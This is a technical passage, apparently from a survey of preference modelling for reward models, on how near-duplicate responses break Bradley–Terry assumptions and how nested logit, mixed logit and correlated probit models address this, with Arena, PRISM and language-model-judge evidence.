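If unrelated answers have no correlation, a k of 1.37 corresponds to ρ = 0.47. The PRISM ratings provide a rough check that doesn't use choices. After the researchers removed each model's average rating, ratings of answers in the same menu had a correlation of 0.50 for versions of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models. The formula gives k = 1.31 from these correlations, close to the Arena estimate, although this value uses only two pairs of versions.

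These correlations can't be estimated from pairwise votes alone, as Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove for normally distributed utilities in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Bakshi and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only a few multipliers, for groups of pairs they defined in advance. Ameli and colleagues had already fitted a model with correlated noise to Arena votes, but didn't connect the correlations to model families.

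The noise could be shared because voters differ, just as raters in the running example differ over detail. If half the voters like a family's style and half dislike it, the arithmetic is the same as in the example with two kinds of prompts. But differences between voters would affect a standard reward model, unlike differences between prompts. Arena votes can't be used to tell whether the shared noise comes from differences between voters or from noise that two similar answers share within a single vote.

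Near-copies may also be easier to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a theory in which similar options have correlated noise and choices become more random when people must trade off several qualities. Comparing D with C means weighing detail against brevity, but choosing D+ over D requires no trade-off. Psychologists have observed less random choices between similar options in experiments since the 1960s, so the direction of the Arena result isn't surprising.

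An experiment could separate ease of comparison from differences in taste by giving everyone the same goal. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) does this for some of its choices by fixing what each option is worth to participants, which makes their mistakes visible. If raters all given the same scoring rule were still more decisive between near-copies, differences in taste could not be the reason.

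On one reading, limited attention would push k below 1, because differences between near-copies should be hard to notice. Bakshi and colleagues make this argument but find k above 1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after careful thought, β is the rater's level of attention, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring a familiar format. Under this model, an even split can mean that two answers are equally good or that raters missed an important difference.

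Their result counts against limited attention as the main cause of the Arena pattern, but it doesn't refute the model. Xing allows β to vary between pairs, and β could be higher for near-copies if their differences stand out. The higher tie rate between relatives also suggests that some voters see no difference. The split of votes between D+ and D may depend on the fault. Raters would easily notice a broken table but might miss a wrong date. If they missed it, their votes would split almost evenly, even if careful readers strongly preferred D+.

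Xing's own analysis of 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models supports the broader claim that one score per model doesn't fit. It measures the share of variation in log-odds that is cyclic, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce it. This share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations that followed the Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence (p = 0.06). Like the Arena multipliers, this result comes from votes pooled across prompts and voters, so it could arise even if the Bradley–Terry model held on every prompt.

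When raters are more decisive about some pairs than others, the fitted ranking can change as well as the odds. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. Raters prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time, but prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model that gives the three pairs equal weight ranks B above A.

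Xing suggests recording response times to help distinguish true near-ties from differences that raters failed to detect. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Reading two long answers is a very different task, and a fault that raters never notice probably wouldn't change how long they take.

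## Nested models

If similar responses share part of their noise, a choice model can represent this by putting them in the same nest. The nested logit keeps one score per response and adds only a dissimilarity parameter, λ, for each nest. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) used it to describe how people choose a home. Homes in the same community share qualities that the researcher can't observe, so someone who likes one of them more than its recorded features suggest will probably also like the other homes there more than theirs suggest.

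### Choosing a nest, then a response

The formulas look like a choice in two stages, although raters don't have to think that way. The attractiveness of a nest G depends on its inclusive value,

I(G) = ln(sum of exp(r(b)/λ) over every b in G that is on the menu).

Raters choose the nest with probability

P(G) = exp(λ · I(G)) / (sum of exp(λ · I(H)) over every nest H on the menu),

where each nest in the sum has its own λ. Within the nest, they choose option a with probability

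P(a given G) = exp(r(a)/λ) / exp(I(G)).

The choice share of a is the product of these two probabilities. If a is the only member of its nest on the menu, λ cancels and exp(λ · I(G)) equals exp(r(a)). If λ = 1 in every nest, the formulas reduce to the softmax rule. As λ falls towards 0, the nest becomes only as attractive as its best member, and raters who choose the nest almost always pick that member.

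*Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model*, from an online text on travel modelling, explains λ in terms of the noise. Each option's noise still has a variance of π²/6, but a fraction 1 − λ² of that variance comes from a component shared by all the nest's members. The correlation between the noise terms of two members is therefore 1 − λ², or 0.75 when λ = 0.5. The shared component can't have a negative variance, so λ can't exceed 1 under this interpretation. McFadden proves that the model is consistent with random utility whenever λ is above 0 and at most 1.

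### Where the ratio condition survives

The odds between two options a and b in the same nest are exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ) in every menu that contains both, because the nest's probability cancels. The ratio condition therefore holds within a nest, but it fails for options in different nests, since the odds of D over C depend on what else is in D's nest. Adding an option from a third nest does not change those odds.

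In *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) show that a wider family of models has the same properties. They call two options similar if the ratio condition holds between them in every menu. If at least three options are mutually dissimilar, choices have a nested form exactly when adding an option x never changes the odds between two options that are both similar to x or both dissimilar to it. The nested logit also assumes a specific relationship between a nest's attractiveness and its members. In another model in the family, for example, a nest could be as attractive as its most noticeable member.

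### How much of its share C keeps

Put D and D′ in one nest and leave C on its own. C has a score of 0 and the other two have a score of ln 1.5, so exp(λ · I) for the nest is (2 · 1.5^(1/λ))^λ = 1.5 · 2^λ. The nest's share is therefore

1.5 · 2^λ / (1.5 · 2^λ + 1),

which D and D′ split equally. With ten equivalent versions of D, 10^λ replaces 2^λ. In the running example, C should keep 40% however many versions there are.

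| λ | C's share, two versions of D | C's share, ten versions of D | δ in the test for near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax rule) | 25% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 17% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 35% | 0.62 |
| approaching 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.69 |

A nest with λ between 0.8 and 0.9, which is typical of the experiment with language-model judges, barely improves the prediction for D′. The ten-version column shows that C's share still falls a long way as copies accumulate unless λ is very close to 0, so a nested model with a moderate λ would predict choices poorly when the menu contains many rewordings of one answer.

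The last column follows from δ = (1 − λ) · ln(1/q), where q is S1's share of the choices within its nest. If the two copies are equally strong, δ = (1 − λ) · 0.69, so the judges' average δ of 0.10, pooled over prompts, corresponds to λ = 0.86. The average within prompts, 0.03, corresponds to λ = 0.96, which would raise C's predicted share by less than one percentage point. The judges didn't include people with opposing tastes, so λ could be lower for human raters.

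### Two responses from one nest

When the menu contains only two options from the same nest, the choice of nest is trivial and

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))/λ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a decisiveness multiplier k = 1/λ. When the two options come from different nests, each is alone in its nest, so λ cancels and the ordinary formula applies. The nested logit therefore allows raters to choose between D+ and D more decisively than those options' results against C imply, which breaks the product rule.

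The Arena multipliers correspond to λ of 0.89 for models from one lab, 0.79 for sizes in one generation and 0.73 for versions of one model. Bakshi and colleagues point out that these values fit a tree of nests in which each lab contains generations and each generation contains model lines. In such a tree, λ must not increase from a nest to a smaller one inside it, and here it falls at each level.

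For D+ and D, λ has to be far smaller. If D+ and D have exactly the same score, the model predicts an even split whatever λ is. A score gap of λ · ln 9 produces the 90–10 preference for D+, so the smaller λ is, the smaller the gap needs to be. If D+ beats C 61% of the time instead of 60%, its score is 0.042 higher than D's, and λ = 0.019 gives the 90–10 split. In the menu of all three, the model then predicts 39% for C, 55% for D+ and 6% for D, close to the actual shares of 40%, 54% and 6%. The same λ gives C just under 40% when the near-copy is D′. One very tight nest therefore fits the preferences over both of the responses added later, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can do.

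Dividing by λ also magnifies errors in the score. With λ = 0.019, if a frozen reward model scores D correctly but scores D+ just 0.02 too low, the predicted preference for D+ over D falls from 90% to about 76%. Near-copies probably share much of their scoring error, which would cancel, but the part they don't share has about 50 times the effect it would have under the ordinary formula.

λ also can't be estimated if every comparison is between two responses in the same nest, such as two samples from one policy, because the data then determine only r/λ. A reward model trained on these comparisons with the ordinary loss learns gaps that are too large for comparisons across nests. With λ = 0.85, for example, a learned gap of 1 implies a 73% preference, but if the two responses are from different nests, the preference should be only 70%. Developers need some comparisons across nests to separate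 λ from the scale of the scores.

### Finding a nest for a new response

A frozen Bradley–Terry model needs only a score for a new response. A nested model also needs the response's nest and the value of λ in that nest. Choices between C and D can't determine λ for the nest that D forms with D′, because D was its only member when those choices were made. The value has to come from other similar pairs, perhaps on other prompts.

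Developers could assign nests by source, treating responses from one policy or one family of models as similar. The source is known before anyone votes, but this method assumes that responses from a common source share noise and that one λ suits all such pairs. It can make a reward model's predictions badly wrong. If the same policy wrote C, D and D′, all three belong to one nest, the ratio condition holds among them, and C's predicted share drops back to 25%.

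Measuring how similar the texts are avoids that problem because it can distinguish responses from the same source. In the version that Bakshi and colleagues fitted to Arena votes, the logarithm of k is a weighted sum of similarity measures, so k can vary smoothly between pairs. This assumes that the measures capture whatever makes raters' reactions to two responses correlate. D+ would score high on similarity of wording to D, since almost every word is the same, but D′, which makes the same points in different words, might score low. D′ should score high on similarity of meaning, but that measure predicted decisiveness less well on Arena.

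Text similarity also doesn't necessarily define nests. Membership is transitive, so if D and D+ share a nest, and D+ shares one with a third response, all three are in the same nest. An editor could turn D into C through a hundred small changes, each producing a near-copy of the previous draft. The model would then have to put C and D in the same nest or put two near-copies in different nests. A multiplier based on similarity can still predict the odds in each pair without nests, but it doesn't provide a formula for shares in larger menus.

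Overlapping nests relax transitivity. McFadden's general formula already allowed an option to belong to several nests, and later versions, called cross-nested logits, give each option membership weights that add up to 1. A detailed answer that opens with a short summary could belong partly with D and partly with C. The model then needs a rule for turning the text of a new response into weights.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that a cross-nested logit can reproduce any pattern of choices if the analyst is free to choose the nests, weights and parameters. A good fit is then no evidence for the model, which makes testable predictions only if the analyst restricts the nests, weights or parameters.

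### The analyst's choice of nests

Even without overlapping nests, *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* counts 25 possible trees for four options and 2,711 for six. It recommends using both judgment and statistical tests to choose among them, but warns against ruling out every structure that looks odd, since some fit well. An analyst who tries enough trees on one dataset will probably find some that appear to beat the softmax rule by chance. Hausman and McFadden's implausible nest of gas dryers and "no dryer" showed that rejecting λ = 1 is weak evidence that the grouping is right.

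The nests can be learned from choices. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) describes a method that searches over valid trees while penalizing the number of nests and levels. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) applies this method to synthetic data and to data on how people travel to work. Kovach and Tserenjigmid instead measure how far choices deviate from the ratio condition within and between proposed nests, and choose the structure with the smallest deviations.

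Estimation is difficult even when the nests are known. According to *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025), if λ is fixed, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum in the weights that determine the scores, but it can have them if the analyst also estimates λ. More importantly for a frozen model, a new response's nest can be learned from choices only if people have chosen from menus that include that response. Learned nests can help with a new response only if some rule based on its text or source assigns it to one of them.

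Bakshi and colleagues answer the objection better because they labelled the relations between models before using any votes. The votes could therefore have contradicted their claim by showing no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. The labels of thirteen models were judgment calls, but dropping the affected pairs gave multipliers of 1.44, 1.27 and 1.12, at least as large as before. This test doesn't show that family is the best way to group responses. The votes also don't independently test the similarity measures, because the researchers developed those measures on the same votes.

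### Performance on votes the model had not seen

Bakshi and colleagues tested their corrections on a random fifth of the votes, on pairs of models they had left out entirely, and on later votes. The correction based on family labels adds six parameters, three for decisiveness and three for how often related models tie. On the 2024 votes, it reduced the average log loss over wins, losses and ties by 0.6 to 1.1 thousandths of a nat (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), from about 1.05 nats. For votes between related models, the reduction was 6.6 to 11.2 thousandths. More flexible statistical models, which had to learn from votes alone which pairs to treat differently, reduced the loss by at most 0.2 thousandths overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs.

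Most of the improvement came from predicting ties. On the random fifth of the 2024 votes, the tie parameters alone gained 0.91 thousandths over all votes, compared with 0.96 for the full correction. The tie parameters would not help a reward model whose raters must always pick one response.

The decisiveness parameters slightly improved the predicted odds of winning between related models. The calibration slope measures how much the true log-odds change when the predicted log-odds change by 1, so a slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to even. For votes between related models in the random fifth, the slope was 1.09 (1.06 to 1.14) with plain scores and 1.04 (1.00 to 1.08) with the decisiveness correction. On later votes, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

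Log loss is rather insensitive here. If the true log-odds are k times a predicted gap g, correcting the prediction reduces the average loss by about (k − 1)²g²/8 when the odds are near even. For k = 1.1 and g = 0.5, the reduction is only about 0.0003 nats, and the predicted win rate changes by about one percentage point. A correction that is useful for judging a new version against an old one could therefore barely reduce the log loss.

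In the test that most resembles adding a new response, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers on the 2024 votes and kept them fixed. They then scored the models in the 2025 release using only votes between unrelated models, and predicted the votes between related ones. The correction based on family labels improved the log loss for wins by 0.14 thousandths, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, so the test is inconclusive. They specified the test before running it, but had already analysed the 2025 votes for other purposes.

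The multipliers also tended to overcorrect. The researchers repeated the test within the 2024 data, using earlier votes to predict contests involving newer models. Across all settings, the frozen family multipliers lowered the calibration slopes from between 1.03 and 1.11 with plain scores to between 0.88 and 0.95. In the tests within 2024, they raised the typical error in predicted win rates by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. A frozen correction based on text similarity did better on the 2025 release, moving the slope from 1.11 to 1.00 and reducing the typical error from 3.1 to 2.8 points, although its gain in log loss was also too uncertain to establish.

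A smaller multiplier would have worked better for the new models. The best single multiplier for votes between relatives, given scores from unrelated votes, was about 1.1, well below the frozen multiplier of 1.41 for versions. Errors in the scores explain almost none of the difference, because each Arena model has so many votes. A reward model's scores for individual responses may not be as accurate, so overcorrection could be a more serious problem there.

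### Estimates from menus of three

Bakshi and colleagues had language-model judges choose from both pairs and menus of three, so they could check whether a λ estimated from pairs also predicts choices from larger menus. They estimated λ separately for each menu size, using a model that allowed for each judge's preference for certain positions and for occasional random choices.

| Judge | Versions, pairs | Versions, menus of three | Sizes, pairs | Sizes, menus of three |
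|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.81 |

For menus of three, seven of the eight estimates are below 1, and five of those have intervals that exclude 1. These estimates use one score per model across all 200 prompts, so differences between prompts may account for part of the apparent similarity, as they probably did for the pooled δ.

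The exception is Claude Haiku 5.5's estimate of 1.21 (1.03 to 1.40) for sizes. Applied to D′, it would give C only 22%, less than the softmax rule does. The estimate is outside the range that is consistent with random utility for every possible set of scores. Herriges and Kling note in *Testing The Consistency of Nested Logit Models with Utility Maximization* that applied researchers often get estimates outside this range.

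A weaker condition applies if the model only has to be consistent with utility maximization for the scores that occur in the data. *Tests for the consistency of three-level nested logit models with utility maximization* (Gil-Moltó and Hole, 2003) gives the limit as λ ≤ 1/(1 − P) for a nest of two with a combined share P. Above this limit, improving one member of the nest would increase the other's share, which can't happen if raters choose the option with the highest utility. A λ of 1.21 satisfies the condition when the nest gets at least 17% of the choices, as two of three answers usually would. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out random utility in these menus, but it contradicts the idea that related answers compete most closely with each other.

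Poor transfer from pairs to menus of three is a bigger problem for predicting shares. When the researchers applied the λ from pairs to menus of three, the model fitted worse than the softmax rule for three of the four judges. The table allows two comparisons per judge, and λ is lower for pairs than for menus of three in six of the eight. One would expect this if near-copies are easier to compare directly, since that would make pairwise choices more decisive without making the copies take choices from each other in a larger menu. This explanation is tentative because there are only four judges and the intervals are wide.

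PRISM is again the main evidence on human choices from larger menus. The estimated λ is 0.59 (0.33 to 0.87) for versions, 1.06 (0.83 to 1.32) for sizes and 0.90 (0.68 to 1.16) for other models from the same lab. A λ of 0.59 would give C 31% when D′ is added. The 0.59 estimate comes from only two pairs of models, and differences in what people want could produce it even if each person's choices satisfied the ratio condition.

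## Mixed models and correlated utilities

A nested model requires someone to decide which responses belong together. A mixed logit doesn't, because it derives how similar responses are from differences in raters' preferences. If raters who like one detailed answer also tend to like another, each answer takes choices mainly from the other when choices are pooled across raters.

### An average over rater types

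In a mixed logit, each type of rater z has its own scores, r(a | z), and chooses by the softmax rule. The share of option a in menu M is the average over types,

P(a chosen from M) = sum over z of w(z) · exp(r(a | z)) / (sum of exp(r(b | z)) over every b in M),

where w(z) is the fraction of raters who are of type z. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, use a more general form in which a score is a weighted sum of features and the weights vary from person to person. If the weights vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, which analysts usually approximate by simulation. Xu and colleagues apply the same average to RLHF and call it a soft choice model.

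Suppose 60% of raters want detail, 40% want brevity, and each group scores its preferred kind of answer 2 points higher than the other kind. A rater who wants detail then chooses the detailed answer D over the brief answer C 88.1% of the time, and a rater who wants brevity does so 11.9% of the time. Overall, D beats C 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 11.9% = 57.6% of the time. The table shows what happens when D′ is added to the options.

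| | Raters who want detail | Raters who want brevity | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's share before D′ | 11.9% | 88.1% | 42.4% |
| C's share after D′ | 6.3% | 78.7% | 35.3% |
| D's share before D′ | 88.1% | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| D's share after D′ | 46.8% | 10.7% | 32.4% |
| Odds of D over C before D′ | 7.39 | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| Odds of D over C after D′ | 7.39 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

The ratio condition fails for the population even though it holds for every rater. Within each type of rater, D′ takes the same fraction of C's share as of D's. But D′ takes 47% of the choices of raters who want detail and only 11% of the choices of those who want brevity, who mostly chose C, so C loses a smaller fraction of its overall share than D does. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled pairwise choices would predict that C's share falls to 27%, but it falls only to 35%.

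How well C holds up depends on how strongly raters prefer one kind of answer to the other. The next table varies the gap between the scores a rater gives to the preferred kind and the other kind.

| Gap in scores | D beats C | C's share with D and D′ | Same share, predicted from the pairwise odds | C's share with ten versions of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | 32% | 29% | 11% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 35% | 27% | 18% |
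| 4 | 59.6% | 39% | 25% | 34% |
| very large | 60% | 40% | 25% | 40% |

With a gap of 2, ten versions of D still reduce C's share to 18%. Within each type, the model gives every version independent noise, so each additional copy is another chance for a rater to choose against their taste. A mixed logit handles copies well only if differences in taste are large compared with this noise.

The model can also fit D+. If the gap in taste is 6 and both types score D+ higher than D by ln 9 ≈ 2.197, then D beats C 60% of the time, D+ beats C 61%, and D+ beats D 90%. In the menu of all three, the shares are 39% for C, 6% for D and 55% for D+, almost the same as those from the very tight nest.

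### What flexibility guarantees

McFadden and Train prove that mixed logits can approximate practically any random utility model. For any positive tolerance, there is a mixed logit whose choice shares are within that tolerance of the true ones for every menu and every observed kind of person. The proof approximates each person's utility by a polynomial in the options' features, with coefficients that vary across people. It then adds Gumbel noise too small to change many choices, just as the noise in the table above matters little when the gap is very large.

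The theorem requires that menus have a maximum size and that the observed features of options and people lie within closed, bounded ranges. Utility must be a bounded, continuous function of those features and of the random terms. People's tastes must not depend on which options they are offered, and ties must have zero probability. The options in a menu must also differ in their observed features and must not become indistinguishable in the limit.

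The last two conditions limit how the theorem applies to copies. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the example of D and D′ because every rater is indifferent between them, although the softmax rule happens to split the tied choices correctly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a single level of accuracy for near-copies that can be arbitrarily similar.

McFadden and Train acknowledge that their theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to use or how many terms the polynomial needs. This may be manageable, since they cite simulations in which fairly simple distributions captured complex differences between people. But even when a good approximation exists, the data may not be enough to find it.

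A mixed logit needs enough features to allow the unrestricted substitution patterns that a textbook chapter by Train credits it with. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) considers models that score a fixed set of options linearly in their features, with weights that vary across people. Such models can approximate every random utility model across menus if and only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no option's feature vector is a weighted average of the others' (the weights in this average must sum to 1 but can be negative). In general, this requires at least n − 1 features for n options.

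For example, suppose the only feature is detail, and a medium-length answer is halfway between C and D in detail. Each rater's feature-based score for it is then halfway between their scores for C and D. The analyst can make the answer more popular by adding a constant to its score, but that constant is the same for every rater. Apart from noise, the model therefore can't represent both raters who like the medium-length answer best and raters who like it least.

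The paper finds the same problem in DVD sales data with four products and two features. Linear mixed logits could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings, and none could produce substantial substitution between products 1 and 3 or between products 2 and 4. In a hypothetical market, a retailer relying on the model removes the wrong product because the model predicts that few of that product's buyers will leave, when in fact a quarter of all customers do.

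An embedding of 4,096 numbers is generally enough to represent any differences in utility among 4,097 responses, but a model this flexible can fit pairwise results without determining what raters would choose from a larger menu. Even if developers knew the running example's pairwise results for C, D and D′ exactly, random utility models could fit them and give C any share from 0% to 40% in the menu of three. C gets 40% with the running example's committed raters, 40% of whom always choose C. It gets 0% if 40% of raters rank the options D, C, D′, another 40% rank them D′, C, D, and the rest put C last, because nobody ranks C first.

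Mixed logits can come as close as desired to either extreme. A prediction about D′ therefore requires an additional assumption, for example, that raters who like D's level of detail will like it equally in D′.

### Correlated normal utilities

A correlated probit represents resemblance between options without specifying what causes it. It is a random utility model in which the utilities of n options follow a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. A nest corresponds to a group of options that share one positive correlation, but in the probit every pair can have its own. The probability that a beats b is

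P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(Σ(a,a) + Σ(b,b) − 2Σ(a,b))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce any given set of pairwise probabilities. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are. When the means differ, a large difference with weakly correlated utilities can give the same probability as a small difference with strongly correlated ones.

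Choices from three options do depend on the correlation. Suppose C, D and D′ have equal means and variances, C's utility is independent of the other two, and the utilities of D and D′ have correlation ρ. C's share of the choices is then

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

| Correlation between D and D′ | Every pair | C's share of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50–50 | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 50–50 | 44.9% |
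| approaching 1 | 50–50 | 50% |

Unlimited pairwise votes would not distinguish these rows, but about a thousand choices among all three options would distinguish the first row from the second.

### Recovering correlations from three options

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that data on three options at a time are enough to recover the means and covariances, up to changes that don't affect any choice. Their argument for three options is geometric.

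1. Only differences between utilities matter, so a rater's three utilities reduce to a point in a plane. Three lines through the plane mark ties between pairs of options, and they divide it into six wedges, one for each ranking.
2. Each pairwise probability determines how far the centre of the distribution lies from one of the lines. If D beats C 60% of the time, the centre is 0.25 standard deviations on D's side of the line.
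3. Stretching the plane makes the distribution circular. The probability that a point falls between two of the lines then increases with the angle between them, so the frequencies of the rankings determine the angles.
4. The distances and angles together determine the means and covariances, apart from the overall scale.

With only three options, best-of-three choices alone are not enough to determine the model's parameters. They provide two independent numbers, since the three shares add up to 1, but the model has four unknowns: two differences in means and three entries in the covariance matrix of the differences, minus one because the scale is arbitrary. Full rankings provide five independent numbers. Developers can also calculate ranking frequencies from best-of-three and pairwise choices together, because the probability of the ranking a, b, c equals the probability that b beats c minus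 the probability that raters choose b from all three.

With more than three options, the estimator solves the problem for many three-option menus and combines the results. Each solution has an arbitrary scale, but if two menus share a pair of options, the variance of the utility difference between those options must be the same in both, which puts the two solutions on the same scale. Errors accumulate along a chain of menus, so the method uses fewer than n² menus, chosen so that a short chain connects any two pairs. It then finds the single covariance matrix that best fits all the menus.

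To estimate every mean and covariance to within ε, the method needs a number of rankings proportional to n²/ε², multiplied by logarithmic factors and by γ^(−24), where γ is a lower bound on the probability of every ranking of every three options. The researchers show that any method needs on the order of n²/ε² observations, because each pair must appear in about 1/ε² of them, and they call their estimator near-optimal.

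That description applies to n and ε but not to γ. Since the six rankings' probabilities add up to 1, γ can't exceed 1/6, which makes γ^(−24) at least 4.7 × 10^18. The bound shows how the required data grow with the number of options, but it is too large to use for planning a dataset. It also doesn't cover the running example, where nobody ranks C between D and D′, so two rankings have probability zero and γ is 0. The guarantee weakens as copies become more similar, which is when the correlation matters most.

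Collecting choices from menus of three or four responses instead of pairs can make a reward model worse if developers still fit the softmax rule. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with factual questions, such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. When a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers, a reward model trained on pairs correctly scored them higher, but a model trained on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers scored GPT-3.5's higher.

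The cause is the same as when C got more choices than D in the menu with D′. Raters who want detail split their choices among the three versions of D, so the softmax rule would score C above each version unless at least 75% of raters wanted detail. A mixed logit or correlated probit can fit the same choices without reversing the order of C and D.

### Results with sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether correlations improve predictions about individual people. They sampled six options for each person, gave the model that person's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. On synthetic choices, correlations made a large difference. The table shows median accuracy in four of the settings.

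| Means | Covariances | Softmax model | Probit from pairs | Probit from threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Entries of plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random | Entries of plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

When the responses' mean utilities are equal, only the person's earlier choices help predict their preference, and using those choices requires correct correlations. When the means differ, a probit trained on pairs can predict well even though the pairs don't determine its correlations.

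The gains on real data were much smaller. Across 16 combinations of dataset and features, the probit trained on threes was between 1 and 5 percentage points more accurate than the probit trained on pairs. However, it beat the ordinary softmax model in only one combination, raising accuracy from 66% to 68% on a sushi dataset in which everyone ranked every option. In 14 cases, the two were equal to the nearest percentage point, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute to strong average preferences in these datasets. The probit trained on pairs was therefore usually less accurate than the softmax model, which ignores correlations.

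The learned correlations were still sensible. Films in the same series had strong positive correlations, such as 0.57 for the two *Kill Bill* films, while *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* had a correlation of −0.45. Such correlations could help developers decide which answers to show together. When the researchers asked for the best two kinds of sushi to offer, the softmax model chose tuna and fatty tuna. The probit trained on threes paired tuna with sea urchin, a divisive option that appealed to different people. In the running example, showing D and D′ would leave 40% of raters without an answer they like, but showing C and D would satisfy everyone.

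### What a new response needs

A frozen mixed model needs a score for the new response from every type of rater. A neural network could provide these scores with one output per type. The proportions of the types describe the raters, so they still apply to new responses as long as the population stays the same. But the score premise has to hold for each output, and the output for a small group is trained on fewer choices.

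If scores are weighted sums of features, the same weights also determine how the tastes for two responses vary together. Let φ(a) be the features of response a, and let V be the covariance matrix of the weights across raters. The covariance between the taste-based parts of the utilities of a and b is then

φ(a)ᵀ V φ(b).

D′ has the same features as D, so the mixed model predicts from the text that the same raters will like both. This prediction doesn't require a label for the pair or any choices that include D′, which is the main advantage of a mixed model over learned nests.

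As with ordinary scores, this works only for features that varied in the training data. Suppose half the raters like tables and half dislike them, but no training response contained one. A frozen model could score a new answer with a table correctly on average and still fail to predict that raters will disagree about it.

The types themselves are also difficult to learn from pairs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result by Qin and colleagues that finite pairwise data can't identify the distribution of annotators' preferences, and that identification requires rankings of at least three responses. They mention expectation-maximization DPO as a method that models a mixture of annotators explicitly. (DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.)

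Pairwise choices can still provide some information about types if developers record which rater made each one. In the example with a gap of 2, suppose the same rater compares a concise and a detailed answer on two prompts. Multiplying each type's two probabilities and then averaging over types gives a 47% chance that the rater picks the detailed answer both times. If all raters had the same scores, the chance would be 0.576², or 33%. A rater who has picked the detailed answer once has an 82% chance of picking it again, compared with 58% for a rater whose choices are unknown. This correlation shows that tastes differ, although a few choices per rater may not determine the full distribution.

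A correlated probit needs the new response's mean utility and its covariance with every other response. These can't be estimated as free parameters for a response with no data, so a function must compute them from the text. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried this for films, using a linear network that takes embeddings of text about each film and outputs a factor of the covariance matrix. When the probit was trained on sets of three films, its accuracy was between 0 and 4 points lower than with separate parameters for each film. The drop was largest on MovieLens when the researchers included films with as few as about 1,000 ratings.

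The researchers held out 10% of the users for testing but used the same films throughout, so these results don't show whether the covariances are accurate for new films. A test of a reward model on new responses would exclude some responses from training entirely, then compare predicted and actual shares in menus that include them.

### When an inferior option helps a better one

Nested logits with λ between 0 and 1, mixed logits and correlated probits are all random utility models, so adding an option can't raise any existing option's share. A rater who chooses D+ from the menu of C, D and D+ must assign it the highest utility of the three, and would therefore also choose it from C and D+ alone. Adding D to the smaller menu therefore can't increase the share of raters who choose D+.

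The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982, violates this rule. Adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not clearly worse than the other, increases the first option's share. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) lists later studies of the effect and of two variants. In the phantom version, people can see the decoy but can't choose it. In the aspiration effect, the unavailable option is better than the similar option whose share it increases.

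In the running example, D+ gets 60% against C, and in the original calculation adding D lowers its share to 54%. If D instead acted as a decoy that made D+ look better, the shares might be 35% for C, 2% for D and 63% for D+. No distribution of fixed tastes could produce that rise from 60% to 63%, however many rater types the model included.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines the effect somewhat differently, as a reversal in the order of two options when a decoy is added. A reversal alone doesn't refute random utility, because adding D′ also moves C from second place to first. The important evidence against random utility is an increase in an option's share.

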